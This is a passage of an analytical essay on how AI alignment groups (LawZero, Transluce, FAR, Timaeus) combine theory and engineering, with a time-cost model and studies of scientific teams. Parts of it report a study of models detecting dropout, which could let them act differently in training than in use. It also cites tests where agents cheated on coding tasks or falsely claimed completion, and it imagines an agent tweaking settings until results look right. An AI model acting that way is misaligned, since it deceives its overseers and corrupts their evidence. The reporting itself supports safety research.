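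Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare its honesty and abilities with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would further train a larger existing model with the new method. The second experiment would be cheaper and produce a more capable system, but Bengio's mathematical guarantee applies only to a model trained from scratch.

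The team had already found that a little further training on anything made most open models do worse on standard tests of ability. Bengio suspects that the original developers had tuned the models to those tests. LawZero would therefore need to compare its honesty training with the same amount of ordinary training, or it could wrongly attribute to its own method a drop that any further training would cause.

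LawZero's first product may well be a screening tool made from an existing model, since Bengio listed this among his short-term plans. Such a tool could be useful, but the theorem would not apply to it, so its success would be weak evidence for the theorem.

LawZero has published experiments on other people's models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They gave each model two sentences and disturbed its internal activity while it processed one of them, either by setting randomly chosen values to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing when the disturbance occurred. Guessing would score about 50%, but with a strong enough disturbance every model scored around 80% or higher, and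 most reached 100%.

A disturbance might push a model towards choosing the affected sentence, whatever the question. To check, Fornasiere and colleagues asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. At moderate strengths, the models still answered at least 95% of these correctly. In another test, the models saw only one sentence and had to say whether it was disturbed. No model wrongly reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths in this test, most models detected dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

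These results matter for safety because developers who use dropout normally switch it off after training. A model that recognized dropout could tell it was in training and behave better than it would in real use. However, many recent models are trained without dropout, and the experiments don't show that any model changes its behaviour this way.

The study gives LawZero another reason to distrust ordinary language models, but it doesn't test the theory behind Scientist AI. Bengio, Oliver Richardson and Damiano Fornasiere worked on both this study and the July theory paper, so some people at LawZero do both theory and experiments. Their published experiments have not yet changed the theory.

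### The job of a mathematical scientist

LawZero's job advert for a *Mathematical Scientist for AI Safety Research* shows most clearly how it plans to join theory and engineering. The mathematician would refine the requirements for building Scientist AI safely and prove guarantees that hold with limited data and compute. This would fill a gap in the July paper, whose claims about accuracy depend on data and compute growing without limit.

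The mathematician would also help decide which experiments come first and help engineers design them, so the theory would shape experiments from the start. The mathematician would help test the system later, "as the system matures". There is nothing in the advert about revising a theorem after a bad result. The listed qualifications include a doctorate and skill at turning informal ideas into mathematics, but not programming.

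Bengio similarly told 80,000 Hours that he is willing to cut corners on engineering but wants theory to guide "the right scrappy choices". The ban on rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers is one example. It changes the training procedure only slightly, and engineers might not have thought of it without the theory.

Experiments could still force a large change in the theory. Bengio and colleagues assume that a model can learn the difference between a fact and a claim from areas such as mathematics, then apply it to subjects with hardly any verified facts. They accept that only evidence can support this assumption. Bengio expects that a model that couldn't apply the distinction to new subjects would give uncertain answers about politics or psychology. That would be safer than confident errors, but a screening tool that was uncertain about most human affairs would block too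 much to be useful.

### Transluce's methods for studying AI systems

Steinhardt's lab had tried out engineers from FAR before he and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. They wrote in their launch letter on LessWrong that Transluce would train AI systems to explain other AI systems to people. Transluce mainly produces methods and software, so its engineers can start without waiting for a theorem.

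One early tool describes what individual neurons in a language model respond to, and lets users switch them off. In a comment on the letter, a user reported asking a Llama model how many times "r" appears in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user switched them off, the model correctly answered two. This is one anecdote, but switching neurons off gives better evidence that they caused the error than seeing them active does.

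Transluce also trains "investigator agents", AI systems that search for prompts that elicit a particular behaviour from another model. Random testing usually misses rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one reply out of 100,000, a tester who reads 1,000 random replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Transluce developed a training method called PRBO to help investigators find such behaviour with realistic prompts. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund from around the end of 2025, Transluce said it had used the method to find that some open models would recommend self-harm to users.

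Transluce's most widely used tool is probably Docent, which helps people analyse long records of what AI agents have done. According to the appeal, more than 25 organizations had used it, including Anthropic, DeepMind and academic labs at Princeton and the University of Illinois. With that many users, Transluce can quickly learn whether its ideas work in practice.

It is less clear what Steinhardt's university group contributes. The appeal describes Transluce's engineers and scientists but doesn't mention Berkeley students or say whether they helped staff build any of these tools. Transluce offers engineering on a larger scale than most professors could afford. It sought $11 million for the year and planned to spend about 60% on its existing research, including new engineers, an infrastructure team and ten times as much compute. About a fifth of its funding came from its own earnings.

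### What shared leadership solves and what it strains

Like Murfet at Timaeus, Bengio and Steinhardt have no separate organization to persuade. Bengio can apply a requirement from his mathematics to the next training run and assign the theorists whatever problem the run exposes. The engineering is still a large task. LawZero took 13 months from its launch to publish its main theory paper, and it expected to need until 2027 to demonstrate a product.

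Bengio also has many other demands on his time. He chaired the second International AI Safety Report and told 80,000 Hours that he had talked to at least a dozen governments in the past year. In October 2026, he published an open letter in Transformer urging people who prioritize safety to leave the leading AI companies (Bengio, 2026). Sam Ramadori, a former startup chief executive, shares the work of running LawZero as co-president and executive director. Even so, LawZero's advert says a mathematician who can regularly travel to conferences with Bengio will "significantly accelerate the work", which suggests that his attention is scarce. Steinhardt is also both a chief executive and a professor, but Transluce has a chief scientist and a head of governance to share the work.

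Students may find it hard to refuse a project, or to publish a result that damages it, when their supervisor also runs the nonprofit. There seems to be little public evidence on whether this has happened at either organization. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that many of his students broadly agree with him about the dangers of AI but worry about their careers and salaries. This suggests they don't all feel obliged to follow him into safety research, but a supervisor is not the best source on his students' independence.

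LawZero's most serious weakness is that its theory and engineering both depend on Bengio's judgement. FAR could decline to lend engineers to a theorist whose ideas it doubted, but LawZero exists to pursue Bengio's ideas. Wiblin reports that critics think Scientist AI may be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars are enough for a proof of concept, which could then persuade companies to pay for a full-sized model.

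LawZero appointed a board and an advisory council in January 2026 to guide Bengio's research, according to Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. The board includes Bengio, the founder of the Nike Foundation, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. These last three are better placed to judge how LawZero should use its technology than to judge whether R and C are small.

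LawZero's *Team* page lists outside researchers who are qualified to criticize its work, including Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, the head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and academics from several universities. Bengio also advises Transluce, so he and Steinhardt can give each other expert criticism, but neither can stop the other's project.

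## The cases compared: time saved and the cost of coordination

The five main arrangements all paired engineers with theorists, but they differed in who set the priorities and whether the two groups stayed in separate organizations.

| Case | What theorists supplied | What engineers supplied | Who set priorities | Early result and time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI and UMass | A published algorithm | A software toolkit, written mainly by one engineer | Philip Thomas and his group | Toolkit paper, about 1 to 2.5 years after BERI's job advert | It is unclear who maintains the toolkit |
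| FAR and its university partners | The idea and search method for attacking a Go program | Training runs, evaluations and a defence to attack | FAR's leaders | Go paper, 4 months after FAR's launch | FAR moved most of its research in-house by the end of 2023 |
| Melbourne and Timaeus | The LLC and a way to estimate it | Experiments on language models, and probably some theory | Mainly Daniel Murfet | Paper on developmental stages, 4 months after Timaeus's launch | Murfet joined Timaeus in 2025, and it merged into Resolution in 2026 |
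| LawZero | A design for Scientist AI, mostly by its own theorists | Experiments on existing models, with a prototype to follow | Yoshua Bengio | Main theory paper, 13 months after launch | It plans to demonstrate products in 2027 |
| Transluce | Methods for studying AI systems (the Berkeley group's part is unclear) | Working tools | Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann | A tool that describes neurons, time unknown | It continues to expand |

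None of these cases has a control group, so the dates can't show how much time anyone saved. The jobs were also very different. Timaeus and Melbourne spent four months applying an existing estimator, whereas LawZero spent 13 months working out the theory for a new kind of AI system. Each period starts from a launch or a job advert, although some of the work had begun earlier.

### How much time faster engineers can save

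A simple model can at least show when lent engineers are likely to help. Suppose a theory group working alone would spend T months on theory and E months on engineering. Outside engineers do the engineering s times faster, but handovers cost c months, because the theorists have to explain their definitions, the engineers have to explain their results, and each side sometimes waits for the other. The project then takes

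T + E/s + c

months. The table applies this to two projects that would each take a year without help:

| | Theory-heavy project | Engineering-heavy project |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, T | 8 months | 4 months |
| Engineering without help, E | 4 months | 8 months |
| Total with engineers three times as fast and no handover cost | 9.3 months | 6.7 months |
| Total with one month of handovers | 10.3 months | 7.7 months |
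| Handover time that would cancel the benefit | 2.7 months | 5.3 months |

The engineers are equally good in both projects, but they save twice as much time on the engineering-heavy one, not counting handovers. The theory-heavy project would take at least eight months even if the engineering took no time.

c should also include the time spent on recruitment and training. If it takes four months to find an engineer and teach them the theory, the theory-heavy project takes 13.3 months, which is longer than it would have taken without help, while the engineering-heavy project takes 10.7 months, which is still shorter. A standing team like FAR's does most of its recruitment and training once and spreads that time over several projects.

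The time spent on handovers also adds up when theory and experiment keep changing each other. Suppose each round of explaining, testing and reporting back takes a month. The engineers would stop saving time after two rounds on the theory-heavy project and after five on the engineering-heavy one. Integrating theory and experiment therefore takes a lot of time when two organizations communicate slowly.

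The quickest way to use outside engineers is to have theorists and engineers work at the same time. If neither needs the other's results, the engineering-heavy project could take as little as four months plus handovers, but the experiments can't affect the theory until both are finished. BERI's work with UMass was close to this, since the professors could keep writing theory while Austin Hoag built the toolkit.

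Building the toolkit was almost entirely engineering, because the algorithm already existed. The Go attack also took a lot of engineering, but much of that was computing time. Training the ring adversary would have taken nine months on eight GPUs but only about five weeks on 64. Some of the value of s therefore comes from hardware, which a theory group with enough money could rent without a nonprofit's help. Transluce also does mostly engineering, and it avoids handovers between organizations by employing the people who devise its methods.

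Melbourne's work was mostly theory at first and later became mostly engineering. Faster engineers probably couldn't have saved much of the 34 months it took to find an estimator for large networks, because nobody yet knew what program to write. The first results on a language model came six months after the estimator. LawZero's work has been mostly theory so far, and its engineers will matter more once it has a finished training method to test.

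The model leaves out the limit on the theorist's time. If an experiment takes an engineer a month and then takes the theorist a week to interpret, four engineers fill the theorist's whole month, and a fifth produces results the theorist has no time to interpret. Timaeus's shortage of senior researchers in early 2024 makes sense if the organization was near that limit.

### What studies of scientific teams found

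Cummings and Kiesler (2007) studied handover costs in other sciences. Their paper, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, examined 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that involved more universities coordinated less and achieved fewer outcomes, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing up responsibilities and passing knowledge between investigators predicted better results. In their statistical analysis, poor coordination accounted for the disadvantage of working across universities.

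This suggests, but doesn't prove, that partners can reduce the drawbacks of working together by coordinating more. Projects that were already going badly may have stopped holding meetings. Perhaps only the hardest problems need several universities, which would make those projects look worse however well they were run.

The same researchers' earlier study of 62 projects is more encouraging for mathematicians who work with engineers. According to its abstract, in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects spanning more disciplines had as many good outcomes as those spanning fewer, but projects spanning more universities did worse. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped slightly. If the finding transfers, the organizational boundary between Melbourne and Timaeus should have been a bigger problem than the difference between algebraic geometry and programming.

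The effect may be milder in alignment, though. The paired arrangements usually joined one main theory group to one nonprofit, while the studies measured what happens as the number of universities grows. In later work on 3,911 pairs of collaborators, Cummings and Kiesler also found that having worked together before reduced the harm from distance and disciplinary differences. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden had organized a summit together before they founded Timaeus, whereas BERI advertised for an engineer whom the UMass group might never have met. The Timaeus partners also met in person more than one would expect given their remote office. In its first months, Timaeus ran a week-long conference in Oxford, followed by two days for senior researchers on long-term open problems.

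Some friction between universities comes from their rules. In slides about work in progress, Cummings (2010) listed possible sources of trouble, including teaching schedules, promotion, authorship, funding for doctoral students, and patent agreements. A nonprofit has no teaching terms and seldom needs to promote anyone for publishing in a particular journal. Authorship can still cause trouble, because a doctoral student may need to be first author on work that an engineer mostly did. FAR.AI promised its engineers authorship, but the promise did not cover the order of names.

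Distance may affect who contributes ideas. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020. They called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the older papers it drew on. By this measure, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA was extremely disruptive, while the 2001 paper on the human genome mainly developed existing work.

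About 28% of papers by teams in a single city were disruptive, compared with 22% of those by teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of this gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, leaving 20.4% against 19.5%. A difference of less than one percentage point is far too small a basis for deciding where an alignment group should put its staff. Papers by teams whose members were farther apart also received more citations in their first five years.

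The differences in people's roles were larger. Lin and colleagues examined statements of who did what in 89,575 papers from four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when they worked with people in their own city, but in 51% when they worked remotely. Their share of experimental work barely changed, at 42% and 43%. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation counts conceived the research together 33% of the time. When one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other, that share fell to 23%. In teams that shared a city, the difference in citations hardly mattered.

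These findings apply most directly to a junior engineer who works remotely for a famous professor. Such an engineer may receive tasks without hearing the discussion behind them, and so may not notice when a result undermines the idea. However, the study compared cities, not employers. Murfet's Timaeus colleagues worked remotely but had helped write the research agenda. An engineer employed by a university can work near the professor and still only take orders.

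Small teams have an advantage here. In *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), Haeussler and Sauermann analysed contribution statements from 12,964 articles. The proportion of specialists, who took part in few activities, rose with team size and levelled off at about 30% in teams of 15. The proportion of generalists levelled off at about 18% in teams of ten. Members of small teams were more likely to share conceptual work, such as designing the study, than empirical work, while the reverse was true in large teams.

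The main Melbourne and Timaeus experiments had two to six authors, and it was fairly normal for theorists and engineers to share ideas in teams of that size. If Resolution reaches 80 people and forms larger project teams, this sharing may not continue, and a smaller group could end up doing most of the conceptual work even though everyone has the same employer.

Haeussler and Sauermann also found that interdisciplinary teams divided their work more sharply, but that the effect depended on whether a team combined specialists, such as an engineer and a biologist, or employed people who knew both subjects. Timaeus was closer to the second kind, since Hoogland and van Wingerden had trained in physics and learned SLT before they ran its experiments. Their background probably reduced the work of handovers more than any schedule of meetings could have.

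*Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, whose title states its main conclusion, also distinguishes leading from supporting roles. It counts conceiving research, interpreting results and writing as leadership, and performing experiments and analysing data as support. By that division, an engineer who only delivers a graph is supporting the research, while one who works out what the graph means is helping to lead it. The paper does not independently confirm Lin and colleagues' findings about roles, because it draws on the same number of contribution statements from the same four journals over the same years.

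These studies all cover ordinary science, where researchers can wait years for citations to accumulate. None measured whether an experiment corrected a theory. A paper can be highly cited, or even disruptive, without any such correction, so the studies are better evidence about coordination and roles than about integration.

### What physicists gained by staying separate

One argument for keeping theorists and engineers apart comes from the history of physics. Peter Galison argues in *Trading Zone* that disunity makes science stronger. Twentieth-century physics had separate communities of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each with its own journals, meetings and standards of proof. These communities went through upheavals at different times. When quantum mechanics transformed theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters kept measuring spectra and specific heats much as before. Galison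 compares this to a bricklayer staggering the joints so that a crack can't run straight through the wall.

Theorists and experimenters worked together by trading predictions for results, and neither had to accept the other's view of what these meant. In the early 1900s, Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein disagreed about what an electron's mass was, but they all agreed that measurements of fast electrons could help decide between their theories. When the experimenter Kaufmann's results went against Lorentz's hypothesis, Lorentz said he had to abandon it. Einstein questioned how well Kaufmann had done the experiment but accepted that it was relevant. In continental Europe, theorists and experimenters often worked in separate institutes and did much of this trading by post.

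In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison calls this "incomplete coordination". Two people who swap a salt shaker for a statuette have to agree on the swap, but one can treat the statuette as a religious object and the other as an ornament.

The LLC works in a similar way. Mathematicians use it to describe the geometry of a model's loss, and engineers can plot the same estimate as a curve to see when to look for a new structure in a network. Engineers could keep using it this way even if theorists later changed their explanation of it. In a similar case, Timaeus gave up the idea that important changes in training must be fast, but its measurements of those changes remained useful.

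Trading can also hide a disagreement. The change to nβ that made the sampler practical for transformers also weakened its link to Watanabe's theorem. An engineer who only wants to find developmental stages can accept that, but a theorist who treats the same curve as a test of SLT has to know about the change. If the partners exchange numbers without discussing such details, they save time but might draw conclusions that the numbers don't support.

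Galison's history shows the limits of working at a distance. At MIT's wartime radar laboratory, theorists at first visited only as consultants. An experimental physicist there complained that seminars left out too much detail and that people didn't read the reports. He wanted physicists to work in the same group, which he called a "far swifter and more painless method" of spreading new designs. The laboratory, which eventually employed 3,900 people, put physicists and electrical engineers at neighbouring desks.

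That closeness also changed theory. To calculate how microwaves behave in hollow metal pipes, the physicist Julian Schwinger adopted a method from electrical engineers, who often replaced a complicated component with a simple imaginary circuit that had the same outward behaviour. After the war he took a similar approach to the quantum theory of electrons and light, separating the quantities that experimenters could measure from high-energy details that nobody could calculate. Schwinger himself later made the connection. Murfet and Timaeus have not yet produced such a clear example of engineering practice leading to new mathematics.

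After the war, though, theoretical and experimental physicists remained separate communities. Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, kept them in distinct groups, but they held a joint seminar every Friday and met informally in offices and the cafeteria. *What's New at FAR.AI* describes a similar but much smaller arrangement in Berkeley, where FAR.AI's coworking space had about 40 members from several organizations and a weekly seminar by the end of 2023. Such an arrangement costs much less than a merger and doesn't require anyone to change employer.

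Alignment groups may be too small for the rest of Galison's argument to apply. Two organizations can benefit from separate traditions only if each has enough people to keep its own tradition going. Physics had many theorists and experimenters, so the two groups could keep working together when one person left. In the transformer experiments, the Melbourne side was mostly Murfet.

### What coding agents change

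Theorists can now give much of their programming to AI agents instead of a nonprofit. Resolution says coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and made automated experiments feasible. If agents make engineering *a* times faster for everyone, a theory group working alone takes *T* + *E*/*a* months. With lent engineers who are still three times as fast, it takes *T* + *E*/(3*a*) + *c*.

Here are the results for the engineering-heavy project, with one month of handovers:

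| Speed-up from agents, a | Theory group alone | With lent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 7.7 months |
| 3 times | 6.7 months | 5.9 months |
| 5.3 times | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | 4.8 months | 5.3 months |

At a tenfold speed-up, the theory group would spend only 0.8 months on engineering, so no engineer could save enough time to offset a month of handovers. In the theory-heavy project, the benefit of collaborating would disappear once agents made engineering 2.7 times faster.

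The right value of a for alignment research has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between projects. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest a good way to do this. Researchers could take the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project up to some point partway through, and compare how well agents and people continue from there. They could also vary how people and agents work together. Such an experiment on the Melbourne work might reveal whether an agent could have built the transformer experiments from the 2023 estimator paper. The agent's training data would have to end before the later papers appeared, because otherwise it might reproduce the answers from memory.

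The model also applies the speedup from agents to every part of engineering, but agents don't make a given chip run faster. The 200 hours of LLC estimates for the two-layer language model would have taken as long however quickly someone wrote the code. If the eight months of engineering consist of five months of programming and three months of waiting for results, agents that program ten times faster would reduce the whole project from 12 months to 7.5. Three times as many chips could then save up to another two months if the runs divide evenly, while more programmers could save at most two weeks.

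An agent may now be able to write the programs that pure mathematicians would need to use a cluster like the Center for AI Safety's, which makes lending computers more attractive than lending engineers. A mathematics department with a modest budget for agents and access to a shared cluster could run many of the experiments that once required a partner like Timaeus.

Even with a perfect program, a mathematician can't measure the parameters of one of the most advanced private models without the developer's permission. Running many agents can also be expensive. Resolution said at its launch that high success at automation would require "lots of tokens", which AI companies charge for. It was prepared to seek at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million if it could show that many parallel investigations worked. For experiments on the most advanced models, a nonprofit may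 mainly contribute money and permission to use a model, and need engineers mostly to keep the model secure.

Agents can speed up theory as well. AI systems can now settle well-known open problems in mathematics, which should shorten T when a theorist can state exactly what needs proving. A good candidate is a theorem explaining why SGLD works on singular models, which the LLC estimator still lacks. But somebody has to choose the theorem's assumptions carefully, because a proof that covers only infinitely many tiny steps would have little bearing on an engineer's run of a few hundred steps.

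Resolution expects its automated research to resemble ordinary programming with agents more than the recent mathematical successes. An AI system can work through a large set of clearly stated problems alone, while a research programme needs people and machines to build up a large body of work together. Resolution also says its theories will be simplified enough that an experiment could add confidence even after a formal proof. Faster proofs would therefore create more experiments to run and more results to interpret. If T falls as quickly as E, handovers become a larger share of the project.

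### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could be fast and still lead to a disastrous conclusion, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. All four authors were at UK AISI. Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution the following month and are now betting on automation, so the warning comes partly from people who think the idea could work.

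They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are crisp. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system is fuzzy, and human judgement on such questions can be consistently wrong. They also count steering a whole body of research as fuzzy, which involves deciding which directions deserve more work and whether the research is broad enough.

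Agents could make these judgements harder. Developers train them partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's subject to the model being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

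There is some evidence that AI agents take dishonest shortcuts. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and models are more likely to cheat on impossible tasks than on ordinary ones. But a theorist may not know that a task is impossible. An agent asked for a stable LLC estimate where none exists might keep changing the sampler's settings until the curve looks right, which an experienced engineer would check for by asking to see the failed runs.

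Combining results is also difficult because they may share errors. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues think agents will make shared errors more common because many copies of an agent have the same training and parameters.

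Human researchers have this problem too. Three of the main Melbourne and Timaeus papers studied the same kind of 3-million-parameter language model, and most of their experiments relied on SGLD. So the papers' agreement is weaker evidence for SLT than the same number of results from unrelated methods would be.

The warning applies most to judgements about whether to release a very powerful AI system, because a mistake might be impossible to undo. Most of the experiments in these partnerships carry much less risk. If an agent mismeasures the LLC of a small model, someone can measure it again. Theorists can therefore use agents freely for such work if they leave enough time to check the results.

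A separate engineering team could help with that checking even if agents write most of the code. It would have its own habits and less reason to want the theory to succeed, so it might question an assumption that the theorists no longer notice. But if both organizations rely on the same AI model, they may share its mistakes. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from other families, which should catch some of these errors, but not those that come from the researchers' own assumptions.
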